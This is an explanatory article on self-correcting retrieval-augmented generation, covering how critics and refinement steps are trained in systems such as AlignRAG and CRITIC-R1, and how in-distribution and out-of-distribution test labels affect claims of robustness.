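# Measuring whether self-correcting retrieval-augmented generation holds up outside its training data

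## Retrieval, self-correction and domain shift

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever picks passages from a collection such as Wikipedia, and a language model, here called the generator, uses them to answer a question. The passages reduce the factual errors a model makes when it relies on what it learned in training, but errors remain because the retriever can miss the relevant passage and the generator can misread a passage it has. To address these errors, a self-correcting pipeline adds a critic, which examines the draft answer and identifies what to change, and a refinement step, in which the generator rewrites the draft in response.

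Developers often train the critic on question-answering datasets and then report that refinement raises accuracy on those same datasets. Users will have different questions and documents, and refinement may or may not raise accuracy on them.

### One question through the pipeline

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, had crowd workers write questions that need more than one Wikipedia article to answer. One asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* was released. The article on Mother Love Bone names the dead singer, Andrew Wood, and the article on the album *Return to Olympus* identifies him as lead singer of Malfunkshun, the answer. Yang and colleagues call Wood a bridge entity because the question does not name him and the reader has to find him first. Of 100 questions that they classified by hand, 42 had this chained form.

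Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNRAG*, describe a self-correcting pipeline in enough detail to trace the question through it.

Retrieval takes the question $q$ and returns a set $D$ of five passages. The question contains the words "Mother Love Bone" and "Apple", so the first article is easy to find. The second is harder to find because its main overlap with the question is a parenthesis mentioning Wood's later band. Suppose retrieval returns both articles, along with three passages that don't help answer the question.

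Drafting takes $q$ and $D$ and returns a first response $y_0$, a rationale that picks out the useful passages and derives an answer from them. (The printed prompt for this step has a slot for the correct answer, presumably left over from the prompt used to build training data. One of the paper's generators scores only 18.5% on HotpotQA without a critic, which would be very unlikely if it saw the answer.) Suppose the draft identifies Wood and then answers "Pearl Jam", because the *Return to Olympus* passage also mentions Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam, who compiled the record.

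The critique step takes $q$, $D$ and $y_0$ and returns a comment $\Delta y_0$. The critic gets only the same five passages as the generator. That is enough here because the passage links Pearl Jam to Gossard and Malfunkshun to Wood, and the critic can point this out. If the retriever had missed that passage, the critic could at best have objected that nothing supported the draft. Wei and colleagues concede that critiques get worse when none of the passages is relevant.

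Refinement takes all of this and returns a new rationale, now ending in "Malfunkshun". The loop can repeat:

$$y_{t+1} = M_{gen}(y_t \oplus \Delta y_t,\; q,\; D)$$

where $M_{gen}$ is the generator and $\oplus$ stands for putting the draft and the critique together in the prompt. The main comparison in the paper stops after one round, and a further experiment runs five.

*CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses five passages and a single search, but its critique has four fixed fields: a verdict (correct, incorrect or unsure), the location of the error, a reason and a proposed fix. A small difference in the refinement prompts matters more than this format. The AlignRAG prompt presents every draft, even a correct one, to the generator as a "weak rationale" in need of correction. Xiao and colleagues instead warn the generator that the critique may be mistaken, and tell it to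 solve the question afresh and ignore unsupported objections. Any refinement step can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and only the CRITIC-R1 prompt includes instructions to guard against this.

### Where the critique comes from

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of self-correction, separates the same stages (initial response, feedback, refinement). It sorts systems by the source of the feedback, which can be the generator itself, a model trained to give feedback, or outside information such as a web search.

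The first arrangement is the easiest to set up. *Self-Refine* (2023) uses one model with separate prompts for drafting, feedback and rewriting, and needs no training. Its weakness is that the model that misread the passage also checks it. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and found no study in which this kind of prompted feedback clearly worked, except on tasks unusually suited to it. They identified producing the feedback as the bottleneck. The survey is a good reason to include self-critique as a comparison, but language models have improved a great deal since then, so it is a poor guide to how self-critique would score today.

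A separately trained critic is meant to avoid this weakness. AlignRAG's critic has 8 billion parameters, while CRITIC-R1's has 3 billion and critiques a 7-billion-parameter generator. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a generator trained on multi-step questions with attached passages until it stopped improving. Adding a critic, trained afterwards for that generator, still raised success from 49.69% to 63.56%. This large gain was measured on the task that both models had trained on.

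An outside check gives the model evidence that the draft did not use. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), an older system unrelated to CRITIC-R1, has the model search Google for the question and its own proposed answer, then revise. One task was to name a screenwriter of the film *Evolution* who also co-wrote a film with Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The draft named David Diamond, and after two searches the model changed this to David Weissman. The scorer marked the answer as corrected because the reference answer lists Weissman, but the search results credit both men with both films, so they support the draft equally well. New evidence also does not help if the model misreads the question. In another case, the draft correctly placed the headquarters of the Tennessee Volunteers' athletic conference in Birmingham and a search confirmed it, but the model then took the question to be about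 where the team plays and switched to Knoxville.

Gou and colleagues tested revision on HotpotQA with ChatGPT as the model. Drafts written from memory exactly matched the reference answer on 32.7% of questions. Revision raised this to 33.1% without search and 40.3% with it, so nearly all of the improvement came from the search. Their results for drafts that had already used search are more relevant to a RAG pipeline, where the draft also draws on retrieval. Revising those drafts lowered exact matches on HotpotQA from 39.1% to 37.9%, a negligible loss of about six questions in a sample of 500. On the other two datasets they tried, revision still added 8 to 12 points to search-based drafts.

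Some systems mix these sources. In *Critic-R* (2026), a critic's comments feed back into the search, so critique and new evidence arrive together. Adding even the smallest critic raised every score in the paper's comparison, but going from a 32-billion to a 72-billion-parameter critic improved scores little and sometimes lowered them. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a single generator to emit special markers that call for retrieval, rate each retrieved passage as relevant or not, and grade the generator's own output for support and usefulness. The generator is thus trained to critique itself, and it uses the critique to rank alternative continuations rather than to rewrite a draft, as other pipelines do.

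Self-correction can improve answers for different reasons, depending on where the critique comes from. Prompted self-critique uses no critique-training data, although the prompt may have been tuned on a particular dataset. An outside check can raise accuracy simply by supplying a missing document. A trained critic learns patterns from its training examples that may not suit other questions.

### What shifts in a domain shift

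*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) adopts the formal definition of a domain as a joint probability distribution $P(X, Y)$ over inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$. A domain shift occurs when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. In question answering, the input is the question and the passages, and the outcome is the answer.

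Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *To Adapt or to Annotate*, distinguish two kinds of domain shift, which can occur together. They call it covariate shift when the questions and passages change but the right answer to any given input stays the same, and label shift when the inputs look alike but the expected answers differ. (Many statisticians reserve "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs.) Label shift is a problem for a critic because a critique that is right for one dataset can be wrong for another, as when one expects a year and the other a full date.

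A critic also reads the draft, so its inputs depend on one thing more. With $a$ for the reference answer, the distribution of the cases it meets factors as

$$p(q, a, D, y_0) = p(q, a)\; p(D \mid q)\; p(y_0 \mid q, D)$$

provided that the retriever works from the question alone and the generator from the question and passages. The first factor belongs to the dataset, the second to the document collection and retriever, the third to the generator. Replacing the generator therefore shifts the critic's inputs even when the test questions stay put. AlignRAG's critic has to cope with this everywhere, since it learned from the drafts of a model with half a billion parameters and comments on the drafts of models 14 to 28 times that size.

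Within the first two factors, five things commonly change:

- The topic. Calderon and colleagues sorted the SQuAD dataset, whose questions each concern a single Wikipedia paragraph, into subjects such as history, philosophy and technology. Moving between them changes the subject and leaves the rest largely alone.
- The form of the question. Some datasets ask for one fact and others for a chain of two. HotpotQA also asks for comparisons, and several of the sets that Dua and colleagues use have a blank to fill in.
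- The form of the answer, which may be a name, a yes or no, or a paragraph covering every reading of an ambiguous question.
- The document collection. Dua and colleagues took a system trained on Wikipedia to medical abstracts, news stories, a programming forum and Japanese statutes. On the programming questions the retriever returned a passage containing the answer's words 83% of the time, but the answers scored only about 11% on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference. Part of the gap is an illusion of the retrieval score. When they inspected failures of this sort by hand across their datasets, about 65% of the passages contained the right words without answering the question.
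- The retriever. One trained retriever in the same study lost about 15% when its index mixed passages of different lengths, because it favoured the short ones. Setting a minimum length of 50 words undid the loss.

Several of these changes usually happen together. Wei and colleagues used one retriever for the two datasets they held out of training and four others for the five datasets they trained on, so their held-out sets differ in the retriever as well as in the questions. Xiao and colleagues used the same retriever for all their datasets. Both studies used only Wikipedia, which Dua and colleagues regard as a conservative test, and neither result is much evidence of how a pipeline will perform on medical or legal text.

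In practice, researchers classify test questions by dataset rather than estimating these distributions. Questions are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same datasets as the training examples of the component under test, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from other datasets. Many papers use "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" for the same distinction. ID questions are still new to the model because they come from a part of the dataset held out from training. The labels depend on which component is being tested. For example, HotpotQA is ID for the critic in CRITIC-R1, which was trained only on that dataset, but OOD for the critic in AlignRAG.

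### Overfitting and hard data

A model is usually said to overfit when it does well on its training examples but worse on new examples from the same distribution. Testing it on new questions from the training dataset is enough to detect this. The concern about trained critics is broader, so overfitting here means that the gain from refinement depends on features peculiar to the training data. The gain is the pipeline's accuracy with refinement minus its accuracy without it.

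A critic trained only on two-step questions might learn to routinely flag drafts for stopping at the bridge entity. This would help on new questions from the same dataset, because they have the same structure. On questions that ask for one fact, it would send the generator looking for a second step that does not exist. An in-distribution test would show a substantial gain without revealing this problem.

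A low score on new data is not the same as poor transfer, though people easily confuse the two. Calderon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. A model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others. Suppose the same model would have scored only 80 on the second domain if trained on it, and only 70 on the third if trained on that. Poor transfer then accounts for 5 points of the drop on the second domain and none on the third, and the rest reflects harder data.

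In AlignRAG's results, a 7-billion-parameter generator with no critic averaged 56.9% accuracy on the five datasets used for critic training and 13.8% on the two held-out datasets. There was no critic to overfit, so this 43-point fall comes from the questions, the retrieval and the scoring. The size of a fall therefore cannot show, on its own, whether a trained critic has overfitted. Wei and colleagues nevertheless cite a smaller fall for their system than for self-critique when they conclude that it improves robustness "without overfitting to the training data".

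A more direct test is whether, and by how much, refinement still raises accuracy on datasets the critic never trained on. *Critique-RL* (Xi et al., 2026) reports such gains for trained critics, though on tasks not specific to RAG. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 9.02% on in-domain tasks and 5.70% on out-of-domain tasks, so most of the improvement carried over. The difference of about three points could be due to overfitting, or the out-of-domain tasks may have had fewer errors that a critic could help fix.

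## How critics and revisers are trained

What a self-correcting pipeline can overfit to depends on which parts its developers adjusted and what data they used. Five published designs range from a loop with no training to a critic trained on a single dataset, and each can overfit in a different place.

### Prompts in place of training

*Self-Refine* relies on worked examples in its three prompts instead of training. The drafting prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, the feedback prompt adds a comment to each pair, and the refinement prompt also adds the improved output. Each example comment identifies the phrase to change and the change needed. After each round, the program appends the draft and the comment to the prompt, so the next attempt can draw on earlier ones. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most four, or when the feedback contains a stop signal such as a score.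 Developers choose the stopping rule for each task.

Self-Refine's only supervision is its worked examples, so they can introduce overfitting. The original experiments covered seven tasks, including code optimization, sentiment reversal and mathematics problems, but not question answering from retrieved passages. Anyone who applies the method to RAG has to write new prompts, so two RAG papers that both report a "Self-Refine" baseline have probably used different prompts.

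The wording of the feedback prompt matters a good deal on some tasks. When the prompt asked for generic comments instead of specific ones, the score on sentiment reversal fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no feedback it fell to zero. On code optimization, the same changes lowered the score only from 27.5 to 26.0 and 24.8, respectively. A prompt can therefore contain knowledge of a task. If the example comments in a RAG prompt are all about drafts that stopped at the bridge entity, the prompt fits the loop to two-step questions much as training on HotpotQA might.

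### Judgements built into the generator

Self-RAG trains the generator to make the critic's judgements itself. Asai and colleagues first had GPT-4 label examples for each of the four kinds of marker (retrieval, relevance, support and usefulness). They checked 20 labels of each kind by hand and agreed with 80% to 95% of them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the critic to reproduce the labels. It matched GPT-4 on about 94% of the retrieval and support judgements, 80% of the relevance judgements and 74% of the usefulness grades.

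This critic inserted markers into 145,619 training examples, and the generator trained on the result with the ordinary objective of predicting the next word:

$$\max_{M}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M}(y, r \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $r$ is the markers. The training text includes the retrieved passages, but the loss excludes them so that the generator is not trained to reproduce them. The separate critic is no longer needed once training ends.

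About 63% of the training examples were general instructions and conversations. The rest came from six knowledge datasets, including Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google), ASQA (ambiguous questions that need a paragraph covering every reading) and ARC-Easy (the easier part of a set of science exam questions). Asai and colleagues tested on six tasks. One was ASQA, so that test is in-distribution, and another was ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the same exam set. They also tested on PopQA, which contains questions about single facts on named entities, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Neither appears by name in the training list, but this doesn't quite prove they were absent, because one of the instruction sets, FLAN-V2, is a mixture of many older datasets.

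The training passages were also better than the ones the generator receives in use. To build the data, Asai and colleagues searched with both the question and the correct output, and they kept a passage that the critic had judged relevant and supportive whenever there was one. A real search doesn't have the correct output, so the generator may have learned to grade support mostly on easy cases.

The generator and critic share weights, so neither can be replaced separately. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran the Self-RAG procedure on an ordinary Llama 2 model that had not learned the markers. This model answered 29.0% of PopQA questions correctly with the procedure and 50.5% when it read the retrieved passages without it. The trained Self-RAG model answered 54.9% correctly.

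### Scoring the passages

The method that Yan and colleagues propose, Corrective RAG, judges the passages before the generator writes anything. Its evaluator is T5-large, a model with 0.77 billion parameters. It reads the question with one passage at a time and returns a relevance score between −1 and 1. Two thresholds turn the scores into an action:

- If at least one passage scores above the upper threshold, the pipeline keeps the retrieved passages, cuts them into short strips and discards the strips that score poorly.
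- If every passage scores below the lower threshold, it drops them all and searches the web.
- In all other cases it combines the filtered passages with web results.

Yan and colleagues tuned the evaluator on PopQA, which is also one of their four test sets. They held out the 1,399 test questions and trained on the others, nearly 13,000 of them. The PopQA result is still in-distribution, but the test is somewhat harder than a usual in-distribution test because its questions all concern obscure entities, with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month, while the training questions mostly concern better-known ones. The other three test sets (biographies, health claims and ARC-Challenge) are out-of-distribution for the evaluator.

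The relevance labels came from PopQA, which records the Wikipedia page for the subject named in each question. Passages from that page served as positive examples, and other passages from the search results served as negative ones. An evaluator can do well on these labels by checking whether the passage is about the entity named in the question. That shortcut would fail on the HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone, because the passage with the answer is about *Return to Olympus*, which the question never mentions. The negative examples limit the problem a little, since they often resemble the question.

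The evaluator judged retrieval correctly on 84.3% of PopQA questions, compared with 64.7% for the best of three ChatGPT prompts. Yan and colleagues report this comparison only on PopQA, which the evaluator had been trained on and ChatGPT had not. They report the whole pipeline's accuracy on the other datasets too. With the generator from Self-RAG, the gain over standard retrieval was 7.0 points on PopQA, 15.4 on ARC-Challenge and 36.6 on the health claims. Overfitting to PopQA would make the gains smaller on the other datasets. The larger gains are still weak evidence about the evaluator, because the pipeline also added web pages and used different thresholds on different datasets.

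### Critiques written from a contrast

AlignRAG trains a critic that writes comments in prose. Wei and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of five datasets: PopQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, ASQA and 2WikiMultihopQA (whose questions need two Wikipedia articles). To vary passage quality, they paired 1,400 questions from each dataset with passages that contained at least part of the answer, 400 with related passages that contained none of it, and 200 with passages retrieved for unrelated questions.

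The recipe then has three steps. First, a weak model (Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters) and a strong model (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) each write a rationale for the question. Second, a model reads both rationales and writes a critique, explaining how the strong one reaches the answer, listing the errors in the weak one and describing how to improve it. Third, Wei and colleagues fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to produce such critiques. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

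Write $y^-$ for the weak rationale, $y^+$ for the strong one and $\Delta y$ for the critique. The loss in the paper is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta\left(\Delta y_i \mid q_i, D_i, y_i^-, y_i^+\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the critic's trainable weights. The loss is small when the critic assigns a high probability to each word of the prepared critique.

As written, the formula gives the critic the strong rationale as an input. No strong rationale exists when the pipeline runs on a new question, and the training template printed in the appendix does not supply one. The template puts the strong rationale in the output instead. The critic has to write the critique and then a "better rationale", which is the strong model's text in full. If the training followed the template, the loss was in effect

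$$-\sum_{i} \left[\log p_\theta(\Delta y_i \mid q_i, D_i, y_i^-) + \log p_\theta(y_i^+ \mid q_i, D_i, y_i^-, \Delta y_i)\right]$$

The second term trains the critic to answer the question. In use, the critic gets the same instruction as in training, so it will probably write a better rationale after its critique there too. On the Mother Love Bone question, it could comment on the "Pearl Jam" draft and then give a finished argument for "Malfunkshun", which the generator would only have to copy. The user would still get a better answer, but some of the measured gain could come from the critic acting as a second question-answering model, trained on five question-answering datasets, rather than from its criticism.

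The model that writes the strong rationales also receives the reference answer in its prompt and must explain how the passages lead to it. If no passage fits the answer, the model must explain it from its own knowledge. By design, this applies to 600 of the 2,000 questions in each dataset (30%). In those cases the critic learns to produce a correct answer that its passages do not support. This may help with well-known facts, which the critic may remember, but it could encourage the critic to make things up when questions concern a company's internal documents.

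The critic could also fit the five datasets in other ways. The prompt for the rationales includes an extra instruction that varies by dataset. For ASQA and PopQA, it says that a question may have several correct answers and that all of them are needed. For the other three, it says that the question may need intermediate steps. A critic trained on the results could learn to criticize any draft that gives only one answer. The critic's training template, like the refinement prompt, describes every draft as weak. It also always includes a request for faults, so the critic isn't trained to approve good drafts.

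Wei and colleagues also tried training the critic to prefer the strong model's critique over the weak model's, but this version scored lower. The printed template for this version marks the weak model's critique as preferred, the reverse of what the text describes. If the code contained the same error, the comparison is meaningless.

### Rewarding the right verdict

Xiao and colleagues train the CRITIC-R1 critic, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, on 5,000 HotpotQA questions. A larger teacher model reads the question, the draft, the passages and the reference answer, then writes several critiques of each draft. The most common verdict becomes the label, and the best-formed critique with that verdict becomes the example critique.

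After a short round of supervised training to teach the four-field format, reinforcement learning takes over. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several critiques of the same draft and gives each a reward $r_i$. It then compares each reward with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes critiques with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

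In the first stage, the reward depends on the format, the verdict and a penalty for empty or generic comments. The verdict earns the following amounts:

| Critic's verdict | Teacher says correct | Teacher says incorrect | Teacher says unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Incorrect | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Unsure | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The largest penalty, −1.0, is for calling a correct answer wrong. The penalty for missing an error is only −0.3. If a draft is wrong with probability $p$, the average reward is $0.7 - p$ for saying "correct", $1.5p - 1$ for saying "incorrect", and −0.1 for saying "unsure". The matrix therefore favours saying "correct" unless the draft is more than 68% likely to be wrong.

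By the same arithmetic, "unsure" is never the best choice, although Xiao and colleagues describe the matrix as leaving room for abstention. This is because "unsure" beats approval only when $p$ is above 0.8 and beats flagging only when $p$ is below 0.6. Even when the teacher was unsure, the critic gets the highest reward for answering "correct". This fits their finding that "unsure" verdicts became rarer after training.

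GRPO weakens the asymmetry because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If a group contains only two different rewards, only their order matters, so a penalty of −1.0 has no more effect than one of −0.3. The sizes matter when the group is more varied. For a correct draft with two "correct" verdicts, one "incorrect" and one "unsure", the values of $A_i$ are about 0.9, 0.9, −1.5 and −0.25. The 68% threshold therefore indicates what the matrix encourages but doesn't predict how the critic behaves, though false alarms did fall on all five test datasets.

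The second stage adds rewards for the other three fields:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{verdict}} + \mathbb{I}[\hat{v} = v^*]\,(r_{\text{location}} + r_{\text{reason}} + r_{\text{fix}} + r_{\text{aux}})$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the critic's verdict, $v^*$ is the teacher's, and $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the penalty for empty comments. The factor $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the verdicts agree and 0 otherwise, so a critique with the wrong verdict gets no reward for its explanation, however plausible. Without this factor, the critic could be rewarded for describing errors in drafts that have none.

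The reward for the critic's reason depends on how many words that reason shares with the teacher's. The reward for the fix combines shared words with coverage of the teacher's keywords. Doubling the overlap more than doubles either reward. A correct explanation in different words earns little, so the critic has an incentive to imitate the teacher's phrasing on HotpotQA questions.

Several other parts of the recipe come from the same dataset. Xiao and colleagues chose the fields after studying the errors their generator made on HotpotQA. The generator was also trained on the 5,000 questions, so its errors on them may differ from its errors on new questions. It gets about half of the HotpotQA test questions right and three quarters of those in TriviaQA, so a critic that had learned the HotpotQA error rate would flag too many TriviaQA drafts.

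Other recent systems depend less on a teacher's wording or on hand-picked categories. *RAG-Critic* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automatically collects errors from RAG outputs, arranges them in a hierarchy and trains a critic on the broad categories before the narrow ones. *Reflective RAG* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model grade each retrieved passage as useful, redundant or confusing, and corrects these grades by measuring how much easier the passage makes it to predict the reference answer. Its reinforcement learning stage rewards only the final answer and the format, because a model rewarded for its grades might learn to manipulate them. This removes the incentive to copy a teacher, but the cut-off between grades is a percentile of the training data, so it too is fitted to those questions.

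### Fitting a loop without training it

A self-correction loop with no trained parts can still overfit, because any setting that a developer picks by comparing benchmark scores is fitted to that benchmark.

Prompts are the most obvious case. If a developer tries ten equally good feedback prompts, and chance independently shifts each one's measured accuracy by about two points, the highest-scoring prompt will appear about three points better than it is. Prompts tested on the same questions are affected by some of the same chance errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but many reported gains from refinement are only a few points. Worked examples taken from a benchmark's training questions add to the problem by showing the model what that benchmark's answers look like.

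Thresholds are easier to overlook. In Corrective RAG, the upper and lower thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99 on PopQA, 0.5 and −0.91 on the health claims and ARC-Challenge, and 0.95 and −0.91 on the biographies. Yan and colleagues say only that they set these values "empirically". If they used scores on each dataset to do so, the pipeline was partly fitted to all four, even though the evaluator's weights came from PopQA alone. Self-RAG normally retrieves when the probability of the retrieval marker exceeds 0.2, but Asai and colleagues lowered this threshold to 0 on ASQA because the task requires citations. That change is less of a concern because a user would know about the requirement in advance. Self-RAG also ranks its candidate sentences with adjustable weights for relevance, support and usefulness. Raising the weight on support made citations on ASQA more precise but the text less fluent,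 so a developer could tune the weights to whichever measure a benchmark reports.

The number of rounds works the same way. In their five-round experiment, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy mostly rose but sometimes fell in later rounds, for both AlignRAG and their Self-Refine baseline. A developer who reports the best round for each dataset will overstate the gain. If the choice includes stopping at the first draft, the reported gain cannot be negative, so a useless critic would still seem to help a little. Their main comparison avoids this problem by allowing only one round.

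The remedy is to choose all these settings on questions from the training datasets and then keep them fixed. For Corrective RAG, that would mean using the PopQA thresholds on the biographies too. A dataset used to choose a prompt, a threshold or a stopping point is no longer out-of-distribution for the whole pipeline, even if the critic was never trained on it.

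## What makes a test set in-distribution or out-of-distribution

A test set is new to a pipeline if the developers didn't train on it, and the more its questions differ from the training data, the newer it is. The AlignRAG and CRITIC-R1 experiments use seven question sets between them. The pipelines in both studies search Wikipedia for the answers, so the question sets differ mostly in who wrote the questions, how many facts an answer combines and the form a correct answer takes.

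### Seven question sets

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Reasoning steps | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Queries that people typed into Google | Mostly one | Short phrase |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | Mostly one | Name or short phrase |
| PopQA | Templates filled in from a knowledge base | One | Name, sometimes with several correct options |
| SQuAD | Crowd workers looking at a Wikipedia paragraph | Mostly one | Words copied from the paragraph |
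| HotpotQA | Crowd workers looking at Wikipedia articles | Usually two | Short phrase, or yes or no |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Templates that combine facts from Wikipedia articles | Two or more | Short phrase, or yes or no |
| ASQA | Ambiguous queries from Natural Questions | Mostly one for each reading | Paragraph covering every reading |

Some of these sets are closely related despite their different names. ASQA reuses questions from Natural Questions and changes only what counts as a full answer. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA both require chaining or comparing facts from different articles, although people wrote the questions in HotpotQA and templates produced most of the wording in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

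Studies also use the same dataset in different ways. When Xiao and colleagues test on ASQA, they search with a sub-question that states one interpretation of the original question. This removes much of the ambiguity that makes ASQA distinctive, so their ASQA test is probably closer to Natural Questions than the one in AlignRAG is.

### SQuAD without its paragraph

SQuAD's crowd workers wrote each question while looking at a paragraph. A worker who has just read about one championship game can ask what day the game took place, and anyone with the same paragraph can answer. A RAG pipeline receives only the question, which could refer to thousands of games. It may retrieve five passages about a different game, draft an answer that those passages fully support, and still be marked wrong. A critic can't catch the mistake because the question, the passages and the draft are consistent.

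Most SQuAD research gives the model the paragraph that the question was written about. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models this way and cites a human F1 score of around 95. In AlignRAG, the pipeline has to find the paragraph, and a 7-billion-parameter generator with no critic answered only 9.0% of the questions correctly. The gap between these figures doesn't measure ambiguity, because they come from different readers and scoring rules, and failed searches explain part of it. But it does show that "SQuAD" can refer to two very different tests.

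A direct check would be to have annotators read a sample of the questions without the paragraphs and mark any that have more than one reasonable answer. The gain on the remaining questions would be better evidence about the critic than the gain on the whole set.

### One dataset, several labels

Because the label belongs to a trained component, HotpotQA has already appeared as both out-of-distribution (for AlignRAG's critic) and in-distribution (for CRITIC-R1's).

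The labels vary even more among search agents, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to search and what to search for. *PatternBloom* (Ge and Huang, 2026) lists the training data of one such agent, Search-R1, as Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on the same two datasets and cited Search-R1 for the choice. HotpotQA is therefore in-distribution for Search-R1 as well.

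MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining two to four facts, is also in-distribution for some agents and out-of-distribution for others. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, treat it as out-of-domain for their agent, CIPO. Hao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stochastic Exploration*, trained their agent, HiExp, on 8,000 MuSiQue questions. Another agent, ReSearch, was trained only on MuSiQue.

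| System | In-distribution sets | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignRAG critic | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, ASQA | OOD | ID | OOD |
| CRITIC-R1 critic | HotpotQA | ID | OOD | OOD |
| Search-R1 | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | ID | ID | OOD |
| PatternBloom | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | ID | OOD | OOD |
| CIPO | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA | ID | ID | OOD |
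| HiExp | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue | ID | OOD | ID |
| ReSearch | MuSiQue | OOD | OOD | ID |

Because of these differences, a table that compares several systems but labels each column only once can mislabel a test set for some of them. Ge and Huang label their columns by PatternBloom's training data, so Natural Questions counts as out-of-distribution in every row. Among the 14-billion-parameter models, Search-R1's out-of-distribution average therefore includes its 48.6% on Natural Questions, even though Search-R1 trained on that dataset. That average is 48.2%, compared with 50.4% for PatternBloom.

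Without Natural Questions, PatternBloom scores 52.7% and Search-R1 scores 48.1%, so PatternBloom's lead grows from about 2 points to 4.5. The wrong label had put the paper's own system at a disadvantage. The in-distribution columns favor PatternBloom, because it trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA and Search-R1 did not. PatternBloom leads there by 56.0% to 47.0%. On HotpotQA, the only dataset both systems trained on, Search-R1 leads by 46.8% to 43.6%.

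Ge and Huang disclose the mismatch in an appendix but not in the table's caption. They also state in the main text that the systems trained by reinforcement learning share the same training data, but in the appendix they list a different mixture for Search-R1 at every size. A reader who saw only the main table would misjudge which scores show transfer.

Li and colleagues group their datasets by whether a question needs one fact or several, not by whether the agent trained on them. Since their agent and Search-R1 trained on the same two datasets, the results can be regrouped by training exposure. With 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models, their agent beats Search-R1 by about 10 points on the two training datasets and 11 points on the other five. The improvement on the other five falls to about 9 points without Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Either way, nearly all of the improvement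 carries over to the datasets not used in training, which the original grouping doesn't show.

### Natural Questions in CRITIC-R1

A test set can be out-of-domain for one component of a pipeline but not for another. Xiao and colleagues label Natural Questions out-of-domain, which is correct for their critic, but their generator is a Search-R1 checkpoint, and Search-R1 was trained on Natural Questions. The 3,610 test questions may well be new to the generator, but it has been trained on questions of the same kind.

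The critic learned to critique drafts on HotpotQA from a generator that had trained on HotpotQA. The generator had also trained on Natural Questions, which is new to the critic. PopQA and TriviaQA are outside both models' training data, so the generator may make kinds of mistakes there that the critic rarely saw in training.

The gains in accuracy over the generator alone, as judged by a language model, are as follows:

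| Test set | Critic | Generator | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ID | ID | 2.0 |
| Natural Questions | OOD | ID | 5.9 |
| ASQA | OOD | Related to its training data | 2.9 |
| TriviaQA | OOD | OOD | 1.3 |
| PopQA | OOD | OOD | 3.1 |

Under the paper's labels, the average out-of-distribution gain is 3.3 points, compared with 2.0 points on HotpotQA, the in-distribution set. The average gain is 2.2 points on TriviaQA and PopQA, the two sets outside the training data of both components. Under this stricter definition, there is still a gain out of distribution, but its apparent advantage over the in-distribution gain shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.2.

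Natural Questions comes closer than PopQA to isolating how well the critic transfers, because its questions are new to the critic but familiar to the generator. It is, however, a poor guide to how well the whole pipeline would handle unfamiliar questions.

### Different questions about the same encyclopedia

The label "out-of-distribution" doesn't indicate how large the shift is. Awadalla and colleagues use the term "dataset shift" for the difference between two related test sets, such as a change from Wikipedia articles to Amazon product reviews, perhaps with a different way of collecting questions. In the out-of-distribution tests in AlignRAG and CRITIC-R1, it is mainly the questions that change.

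HotpotQA is fairly close to the training data of AlignRAG's critic. One fifth of the critic's training questions came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, so it was trained on many drafts that had to connect two articles. SQuAD differs more, because none of the training sets consists of questions that people wrote while looking at a paragraph. Even so, SQuAD questions are usually about a single fact and have a short answer, like those in Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

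The reasoning changes more for CRITIC-R1's critic, because the questions in its four out-of-distribution sets mostly ask for one fact. A critic that had learned to require a second step should do badly on them. The gains on all four sets are evidence against that kind of overfitting, but they don't show whether a critic trained on simple questions could handle chained ones.

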